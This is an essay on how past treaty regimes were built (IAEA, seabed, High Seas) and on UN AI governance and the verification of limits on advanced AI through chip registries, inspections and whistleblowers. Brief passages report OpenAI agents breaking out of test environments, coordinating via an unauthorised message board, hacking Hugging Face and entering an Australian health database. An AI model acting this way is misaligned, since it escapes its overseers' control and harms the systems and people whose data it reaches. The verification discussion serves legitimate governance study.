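States that help draft an institution's rules can secure themselves a good position in it. Fischer notes that the IAEA's twelve drafters adopted a formula for the Board under which nine of them could expect near-permanent seats and the other three would serve every second year. All the states with continuous seats still had them forty years later, although South Africa lost its seat from 1977 to 1995. Wasil and colleagues find the same mixture of reserved places and regional balance on today's Board, where 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology.

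A consensus rule reassures a leading power during negotiations, but it can later stop the regime from making decisions. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology. The group decides by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the group's control lists.

Material benefits mostly attract states other than the great powers. The IAEA began a full technical assistance programme in 1959, which was worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s. This assistance gave countries without a nuclear industry a good reason to join, but the United States and the Soviet Union were providing it. They benefited less directly, because assistance made other states willing to accept an agency in which the leading powers kept most of the control.

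Investment protection was a late addition to the seabed talks. By 1982 several governments and companies had paid for surveys of nodule fields and did not want to lose the fields to the new Authority, so the conference adopted Resolution II alongside the convention. It allowed a "pioneer investor" that had spent at least $30 million to register a site of up to 150,000 square kilometres before the convention entered into force. The investor received exclusive rights to explore the site and priority when mining began, and in return had to give up half the area in stages.

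The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union as possible pioneers and allowed for four Western consortia, some of which included American companies. Only governments that signed the convention could sponsor a pioneer. The four named states signed, and they registered sites in 1987. China registered one in 1991. All five later joined the regime, and their pioneers received exploration contracts from the Authority in 2001 and 2002. The offer did not persuade the Reagan administration, which objected to much more than the companies' losses.

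The High Seas Treaty contains a similar protection. Its rules on sharing benefits cover the use of genetic material that scientists collected before the treaty took effect, unless a party opts out when it joins. China, Belgium, Denmark and Austria opted out, according to Verdragenbank. Existing collections can therefore stay outside the system, much as the pioneers kept their sites.

Negotiators combined these methods, so the record can't show how much any one of them achieved. For example, the IAEA's founders used at least five of them on the Soviet Union.

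### Why going ahead worked in 1955 but not after 1982

The Soviet Union joined the IAEA talks about a year after the United States threatened to go ahead without it, but the United States stayed out of the law of the sea convention even when most of the world went ahead. The two coalitions had very different resources. The eight governments drafting the IAEA Statute had most of the West's uranium and nuclear technology, so they could have run a useful agency without the Soviet Union. The states that ratified the seabed convention in the 1980s had little money and almost no mining companies, so they eventually had to compromise.

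The Soviet Union could also still change the text, and it secured a larger drafting group and the Statute's link to the Security Council. The United States, by contrast, faced a finished convention in 1982. When other governments later reopened the seabed chapter, the United States took part and signed the result.

Both countries had alternatives to joining. The United States had its own mining law, and the Soviet Union could supply reactors directly to friendly countries. Fischer reports that the Soviet Union had nuclear cooperation agreements with 26 countries by 1968. It could join the IAEA without giving up those agreements or admitting inspectors, whereas an American mining company would have had to choose between a US licence and a contract with the Authority.

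Domestic politics also mattered, as Stalin's death made agreement easier and Reagan's election made it harder. Since 1994 the obstacle has been the US Senate, and the Soviet leadership had no comparable legislature to persuade. Pressure from abroad has little effect on senators who can block a treaty without suffering for it.

The High Seas Treaty is a third test, and its results so far are mixed. China has joined, but the United States and Russia have not. Ratifications take effect after 30 days, so a state had to act by mid-December 2025 to be a party on the treaty's first day in force. Japan joined on 12 December, China on the 15th, Brazil on the 16th and Iceland on the 17th. Only parties can vote at the first conference, which will decide how the treaty's institutions work. That may have encouraged these states to join, although the conference was still a year away and they could have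 joined much later and still voted.

### Is compliance high because the treaties require so little?

Most states have kept most of the rules in these regimes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn against being reassured by records like this. They were responding to scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states usually comply with treaties without the threat of punishment. These scholars blamed most breaches on unclear wording, weak governments or unexpected events, and recommended better procedures, technical help and openness instead of sanctions.

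Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but think it proves little, because states choose which treaties to write. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals, switches to easier music and makes no more mistakes than before. Someone who only counted mistakes would wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

Their measure of difficulty is depth, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two countries that would charge each other tariffs of 100% if they had no agreement. Let C be what a country gains in each period when both keep the treaty, N what it gains when neither does, and D what it gains in a period when it alone cheats. If the other country responds by abandoning the treaty for T periods, cheating does not pay as long as:

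D − C ≤ (C − N) × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

The left side is the immediate profit from cheating. The right side is the benefit lost during the punishment, with later periods discounted by δ, which is 0.95 in the example. As the tariff cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, which makes the sum in brackets 19, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

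The paper's historical evidence is more mixed but mostly supports the same conclusion. The first agreement from the US-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s froze launchers for land-based missiles at existing levels, and the second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s was much more ambitious, and several of them broke it. For more than twenty years, oil tanker operators ignored limits on dumping oil. They then complied almost perfectly with an equipment rule, which ports could enforce by detaining a ship, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

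The nuclear and conventional arms treaties of 1987 to 1991 are counterexamples, because they required large cuts and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many of those weapons it would have kept without the treaties. That is plausible, but it also shows a weakness in their measure, since depth depends on what a state would have done without the treaty, and nobody can observe that.

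One reply to Downs and colleagues is that a shallow treaty can be a first step toward stricter rules, because governments learn to work together and an institution collects information and hires staff. They accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but expect further progress to depend on dealing with states that have an incentive to cheat. Their main example is trade, where governments strengthened the penalties as they made the rules more demanding.

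The three regimes largely support Downs and colleagues on compliance, since the space and seabed rules have mostly held where states had little reason to break them. The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons required little change from the many countries that had no plans to build them, and most of those countries complied. Iraq and North Korea wanted the bomb, so the ban required a major change from them, and both broke it. Detection did not make North Korea comply, although the managerial school had hoped that the likelihood of exposure would deter cheating even without sanctions.

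Among the three regimes, the IAEA is the only good example of a shallow institution that later deepened. At first, members that took no help from it had no duty to accept inspections, but within 15 years it was inspecting whole countries. Its founders had left room for this. An American account quoted by Fischer envisaged that the agency could take on universal safeguards "if and when the Great Powers agree". The space regime had no institution of its own to build on, and it has produced no new treaty since 1979. The seabed regime became shallower in 1994 so that more states would join. Deepening is therefore possible but far from automatic, and the IAEA took its later steps only after serious failures such as Iraq.

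The leading powers have still not accepted universal safeguards, and Fischer wrote in 1997 that they were a long way from doing so. This bears on whether governments must choose between a demanding treaty and one with many members, which Downs and colleagues leave open. The seabed talks suggest that they sometimes must, since Germany, Japan, Britain and Russia joined only after the terms became easier. The end of the Cold War and the convention's approaching entry into force probably helped too.

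The Non-Proliferation Treaty largely avoided the choice by requiring much less of the five nuclear-weapon states than of everyone else, and nearly every government joined. India was among the few that stayed out and it built nuclear weapons, having objected to such inequality in 1956.

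## What has the UN built for AI so far, and where do the United States and China stand?

The UN has set up two bodies for AI: a panel of 40 scientists that reviews research, and a conference that meets for two days a year. Neither can make rules or inspect a company, and both leave out military AI. Governments created them without a vote in August 2025 but have been more divided since. The United States rejects global governance of AI outright. China wants the UN at the centre of it, but did not join a call for binding limits on advanced AI in September 2026.

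### Two resolutions and a promise

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States. It urged governments and companies to develop rules for AI and to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their own AI. This resolution also called for an open business environment that does not discriminate between countries. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to criticise a proposed American rule that would restrict investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

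The United States and China each backed the other's AI resolution, and both resolutions passed by consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on principles for outer space in 1963, but those principles would restrain them, for example by ruling out claims to the Moon. The two AI resolutions dealt mainly with civilian uses and required little of either the United States or China.

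The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, how the UN should respond to AI. In its September 2024 report, the group found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, had no part in seven major initiatives on governing AI (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). That is a strong argument for using the UN, where all of them have a vote. The group's proposals included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but it did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage.

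Governments took up both ideas that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

### Forty scientists and a yearly conference

Agreeing on the details took another eleven months. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The stated aims were to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

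The panel's members serve three-year terms as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, and one of the first co-chairs is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus now the real work begins* describes the members' main task as a yearly assessment of existing research, which they present to the Assembly and the Dialogue. They can also write shorter briefs on specific subjects.

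The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. On 1 July the panel warned that the rapid spread of AI could worsen global inequality and proposed a shared framework for developing AI responsibly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). In September it published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The brief described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

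Two months is quick for a UN body. But OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, and a panel that reviews existing research cannot uncover an incident that a company keeps quiet. The panel is in a weaker position than the International Seabed Authority, which also depends on what companies tell it but can require them to report.

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, alongside a UN technology summit, and will hold its second in New York in 2027. Delegates exchange views and the co-chairs summarise them, so they don't have to agree on a text. The High Seas Treaty took about sixty working days of formal negotiation, which would take thirty years at the Dialogue's pace of about two days a year.

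The second session could produce something firmer. Its co-chairs are supposed to hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* calls this the biggest change from the previous draft of the resolution. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, planned for the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

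Resolution 79/325 covers only non-military AI, according to Telecom Live's *UN Resolution on AI Governance*. So when the Assembly launched the Dialogue in September 2025, delegates discussed only AI's effects on society, the economy and science, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, in Geneva. Leaving out military uses probably made the resolution easier to pass, because no government had to talk about its own forces. But businesses and armies can use the same model, and the UN's new bodies may consider only its civilian uses.

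Funding also limits the Dialogue. In November 2026 Zambia complained that nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). If these countries can't attend, the Dialogue will lose much of its advantage over the smaller groups that excluded them.

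### The American rejection

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025. But a month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only states to vote against appointing the panel, while 117 voted in favour.

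CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the American position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The administration complained there that international efforts tend to promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China has growing influence over those efforts. It would rather set the world's standards by exporting American technology. The United States made a similar choice in the 1950s, when Congress preferred to supply nuclear material to countries directly instead of through the IAEA, although the United States was also helping to build the agency at the time.

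AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump used his speech on 22 September to reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he calls "super intelligence". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

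The next day France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that these risks were the Council's business because AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Barrot also compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, and that Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The United States and China each have a veto in the Council, so it could not impose limits on either.

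The heads of two leading American AI companies disagreed with their government at that meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways for states to assess the most advanced models.

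This differs from the seabed talks, where the American mining companies disliked the terms and their government took their side, but it hasn't changed American policy so far. The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, considers the fears overblown, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

Trump softened his tone on AI in the autumn. In September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He may now be more open to rules at home, but he did not offer the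 UN a role in either November remark.

### What China supports

According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN. In the Xiong'an Vision, released in October 2026, it argues for UN-centred regulation and for more cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt.

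China's interests help explain this. China's AI companies rely on open-source models to win users abroad, while the United States restricts what China can buy and who can invest there. At the Council meeting in September, Fu Cong said every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony". A UN text against discrimination in technology would support China's complaints about American restrictions. China can also expect more sympathy in an Assembly full of developing countries than in a group chosen by the United States.

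The United States and China disagree about where governments should discuss AI, but neither has offered to let outsiders restrict its own most advanced models. Before the September debate, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, endorsed a joint declaration in New York asking for greater oversight of advanced models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). Roytburg reports that neither China nor the United States supported the call for binding measures.

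China is also promoting its own organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the intended headquarters. The United States started the IAEA in a similar way, and the Soviet Union later joined the talks because it wanted a share in running an agency that would hand out reactors and fuel. The United States probably has less reason to join China's organisation, since it has its own AI to export and has already objected to Chinese influence over the bodies it belongs to.

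The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September 2026 the two governments reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents, agreeing on a channel to communicate about them and on further talks. A breach made public that month showed why such a channel might be useful. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June but the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

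A deal between the United States and China could eventually help the UN as well. In 1963 the Partial Test Ban Treaty between the leading powers of the day helped end the General Assembly's deadlock over space. But an incident channel is a weaker commitment than the test ban, because it only obliges the two sides to talk, while the treaty made the superpowers stop some of the nuclear tests they had been conducting.

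### The vote on Russia's draft

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-sponsors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The UN's press release, as summarised by EconoTimes, gives the result as 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, while Russian reports count 42 abstentions. The vote was much closer than any earlier Assembly decision on these bodies:

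| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe AI | Consensus |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on building AI capacity | Consensus |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | No vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | 117 to 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft, in committee | 79 to 57 |

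Little in the draft would bind or restrain anyone. It affirmed the UN's central role in international discussion of non-military AI, supported the two new bodies, and called for technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and help for poorer countries. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) explains that Russia wanted governments themselves to review the first year.

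Much of the opposition was about procedure. During the negotiations, some governments accused Russia of creating a parallel process and of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue. They also thought the draft paid too much attention to open-source technology. Russia removed the most disputed passages, but these governments were still not satisfied. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process (probably the review of the Global Digital Compact) before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural.

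The United States objected to the content as well, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay also voted against the draft.

On the other side, Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in making AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, denied trying to split the consensus and accused Western states of resisting help for developing countries. But two months earlier, Russia had told the Security Council that discussion of AI must rest on consensus. It had also said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, so its draft was hardly a step towards international limits.

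The vote is therefore poor evidence that 57 governments oppose a UN role in AI. Only two of them had voted against the panel in February, and many of the rest have called for stronger international rules. Distrust of Russia may also have reduced support for the draft. The vote also provides little evidence of China's position. Mills presents it as part of a Chinese-led push by developing countries, but Kommersant does not list China among the co-sponsors.

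The seabed moratorium of 1969 is a closer precedent. The Assembly passed it against the wishes of most countries able to mine the seabed. Russia's draft calls for far less, but it too has a majority without the United States and most of its allies. Every UN member sits on the Second Committee, so the Assembly will probably approve the text in December, but that will not make the United States any more likely to take part.

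### Guterres's deadline and the other routes

In September 2026 Guterres asked governments to work towards a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he set a deadline of one year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments took longer than that to agree on a text for space, atomic energy or the seabed. A voluntary framework would save time because it needs no ratification, but oversight of companies would be hard to negotiate within a year while the United States rejects such oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December after ten years, so the deadline will fall under his successor. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of successor is critical.

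Some governments are working outside the Assembly. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The American alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Under it, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Those audits may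 prove stricter than anything the UN has planned, but the Accord gives other governments no part in them.

In 2027, Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China both belong to it, but it works by consensus, so either country could block the compact.

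## Could limits on advanced AI be verified as nuclear material is?

Governments could verify a few limits on advanced AI now, and many more after several years of preparation. Inspectors could count AI chips much as the IAEA counts cans of plutonium. They cannot yet confirm what the chips are computing, which is what most proposed agreements would restrict. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort.

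Arms control treaties may be a closer precedent for AI than IAEA safeguards. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that people working on AI often confuse the two kinds of verification. Safeguards check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons by agreed methods. The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states, so neither has ever had to accept full IAEA inspection.

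A limit on American and Chinese AI would have more in common with the missile treaty of 1987. Under that treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

### What would inspectors have to check?

The evidence inspectors need depends on the rule. To verify a cap on training compute, they need to know how many operations each large training run used and that nobody is hiding another run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes such caps and would check them by tracking chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold above which training may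 go ahead under audit. This requires more evidence because auditors must examine the model and the developer's security as well as the size of the run.

Verifying a ban on certain systems requires evidence of what a model can do or what data it was trained on. Counting chips may not help, because a banned system could be small. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses.

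If an agreement requires safety tests, inspectors must confirm that the developer ran them on the model it later released, not a weaker one. The tests also have to measure the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so a government could prove it had followed the testing rule without proving that its model was safe.

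Incident reporting is the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to find incidents that nobody reported. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports a new channel between the two governments, but it does not help either one discover an incident that the other conceals. Outsiders would have to learn of it from a victim or an employee.

For rules on large-scale computing, Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks:

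1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. Known data centres did no undeclared work.
4. No large data centres or groups of chips are hidden.

A government can cheat by defeating any one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them. Iraq defeated the IAEA's inspectors in the same way, by leaving its declared material alone and working elsewhere.

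### How AI chips compare with fissile material

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Few countries can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | A few companies make the most advanced chips |
| Counting | Easy for sealed containers, imprecise for powders and liquids | Easy for each chip, but there are millions |
| Visible facilities | Reactors are conspicuous, enrichment plants less so | Large data centres are conspicuous, small or underground ones less so |
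| Civilian uses | Few for weapons-grade material | Very many |
| Physical traces | Radiation and particles that last for years | Heat and power use, only while running |
| Amount that matters | Nearly constant | Falls as training methods improve |

In some ways chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Serial numbers have no measurement error, so a list of chips would not have the unexplained gaps found in the plutonium accounts of large reprocessing plants. The narrow supply chain also makes chips easier to track. MIRI recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, partly because many data centres do not train AI. Baker and colleagues prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up very little space.

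But millions of chips are already in use. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million of its H100 chips in 2023 and 1.5–2 million in 2024. A new registry would have to trace existing chips, much as inspectors in South Africa had to reconstruct years of uranium production. Harack and colleagues add that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover or restrict those too.

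The chips' civilian uses are a bigger problem. Undeclared separated plutonium is alarming wherever inspectors find it, but a building full of chips is ordinary, and the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. Inspectors would therefore have to establish what the chips had been used for. North Korea's reprocessing left traces of plutonium that inspectors could date, but a chip that has finished a training run looks like any other, so inspectors would need a record of its use.

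Material accounting does not work for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them leaves the original in place, so the opening and closing stocks still match after a theft. A government would have to prevent the copying or stop the copies from running. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can read them. MIRI thinks monitoring every running copy might be possible if developers could keep the weights secure in a small number of data centres. Neither method can recall a model that its developer has already published for download.

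### A threshold that shrinks

The number of chips needed for a training run is:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A hundred-day run (8.64 million seconds) at the cap would take about 28,900 chips. Housing them takes a large industrial site, which its owner would struggle to hide.

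Now suppose that better training methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third every year. It would then take about 9,600 chips after one year, 3,200 after two and 1,070 after three. If chip speed also doubled over the three years, about 540 would be enough. These rates are round numbers for illustration.

The IAEA has kept its "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material needed for a bomb, fixed for decades and built its inspection schedule around them. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling, as if the plutonium needed for a bomb had dropped from 8 kg to 300 grams in three years. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold and visiting smaller sites.

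Smaller runs are also harder to distinguish from measurement error. Suppose sensors estimate the computing done by a data centre of 100,000 chips with a standard error of 1%, equivalent to the work of 1,000 chips. By the same arithmetic as for plutonium, inspectors could reliably detect a hidden run only if it used at least 3,290 chips. They would almost certainly notice the run that takes 28,900 chips, but would have only about a 28% chance of noticing the one that takes 1,070.

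Governments could leave the cap at 10²⁶ so that inspectors would only have to watch the largest sites. But after three years, developers could stay under the cap and still train far more capable models than the ones it was meant to stop. Developers may also be able to spread a training run over many small data centres, and Harack and colleagues assume that this will cause little loss of efficiency.

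Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capability spreads. Governments could gain more time by also restricting chip production and large experiments on training methods, though Baker and colleagues expect this to be costly.

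### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Record-keeping needs little new technology, secure remote location checks need more work | Reveals the size and location of data centres |
| Data-centre inspection | That declared chips are present and intact | Almost immediate | High, since foreigners enter sensitive sites |
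| Hardware that records or attests to its work | What the chips computed | Pilot projects | Low if it works as designed |
| National technical means | Large sites and some hidden activity | Already in use | No access to grant, but the other side is spying |
| Whistleblower protection | Any breach that employees know about | Soon | Moderate, depending on what employees may disclose |

A chip registry would record each advanced chip, its owner and every later sale. Inspectors could compare it with the manufacturers' records and with the chips on site. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. The closest match to nuclear accounting was an itemised list of the hardware in each data centre. Krawec rated its feasibility low because no international body has the power to demand one. Krawec gave a high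 rating to a public database of news reports, company announcements and shipping records, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission, but it would miss whatever companies kept private.

Chips could also report their location. Several servers send a signal to the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. In its *Summary*, MIRI cautions that today's chips cannot stop a well-resourced government from faking the reply. The technique also interests American officials because it could help them find smuggled chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers who studied its uses and limits for export controls.

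Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, check them for tampering and install cameras. They could also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. These steps would not show what the chips are doing. Power use and network traffic give some indication, because large training runs need fast connections between many chips. Baker and colleagues consider these measurements too coarse to complete any of their four checks.

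A complete pause on training might be simpler to verify than a cap, because inspectors would have to confirm only that the chips were running approved models (inference). In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) argues that a training limit is harder to check but would let some training continue, and warns against putting most of the field's effort into the easier problem.

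Inspectors could also be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million.

Some chips already have security features that could support verification. Secure boot is meant to let a chip run only approved system software, which could be made to keep a log of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions of these features.

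Inspectors could also attach separate devices to the network or the power supply. They would then re-run a random sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the log entries were false, re-running 300 of them would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Re-running entries would not detect work that was never logged.

Examining the models and data poses the main risk to secrecy, and Harack and colleagues propose a way to reduce it. The inspected data centre would produce a short code for each piece of work, called a cryptographic commitment. The code reveals nothing about the data but makes any later substitution detectable. The owner would then send the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and secured together. Computers there would check the data against the code, run the other side's tests and release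 only the results.

Both governments would have to trust the equipment. Inspectors cannot examine all of an advanced chip's structure without destroying it, so Harack and colleagues favour separate devices made with older, simpler technology. They think such devices might take only months to design and install. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because precise monitoring could require millions of devices and several methods for analysing their data do not exist yet.

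Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two early trials. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds this equipment, is testing network devices on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. These trials are useful, but testing a rack in a friendly laboratory is much easier than monitoring a national network of data centres whose owner wants to cheat.

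**National technical means.** Satellites can spot large data centres and power plants, and intelligence agencies may discover hidden ones. Neither can reliably track all the computing inside a rival's data centres. Countries without strong intelligence services would have to depend on others. Baker and colleagues suggest they could count on the United States and China to watch each other.

A treaty could protect this kind of monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, all in treaties between two parties. A worldwide AI treaty with such a clause would be the first of its kind.

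Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because they involve so many people, any of whom could become a whistleblower. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. A government could therefore reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, carefully vetted group, and AI that automates research would make such a group more productive.

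Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging insiders to report violations through rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings with inspectors. The United Nations (2025) also included whistleblower protection in a brief on verifying frontier AI, and noted that companies' own reports do not replace outside oversight. But insiders may take years to speak up, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme, so a government could not count on an early warning.

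### How soon could this work?

Recent assessments agree that the technical tools are not ready. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to pace AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. They wrote that the world lacks the necessary technical and governance tools (Fortune, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that they asked for collective action because a company or country that slowed down alone could fall behind, so each needs a way to confirm that the others have slowed too.

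In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let them reopen for permitted work. This seems right, because an idle data centre is much easier to check than a busy one. But it would make an early agreement very expensive, since the same data centres serve the public.

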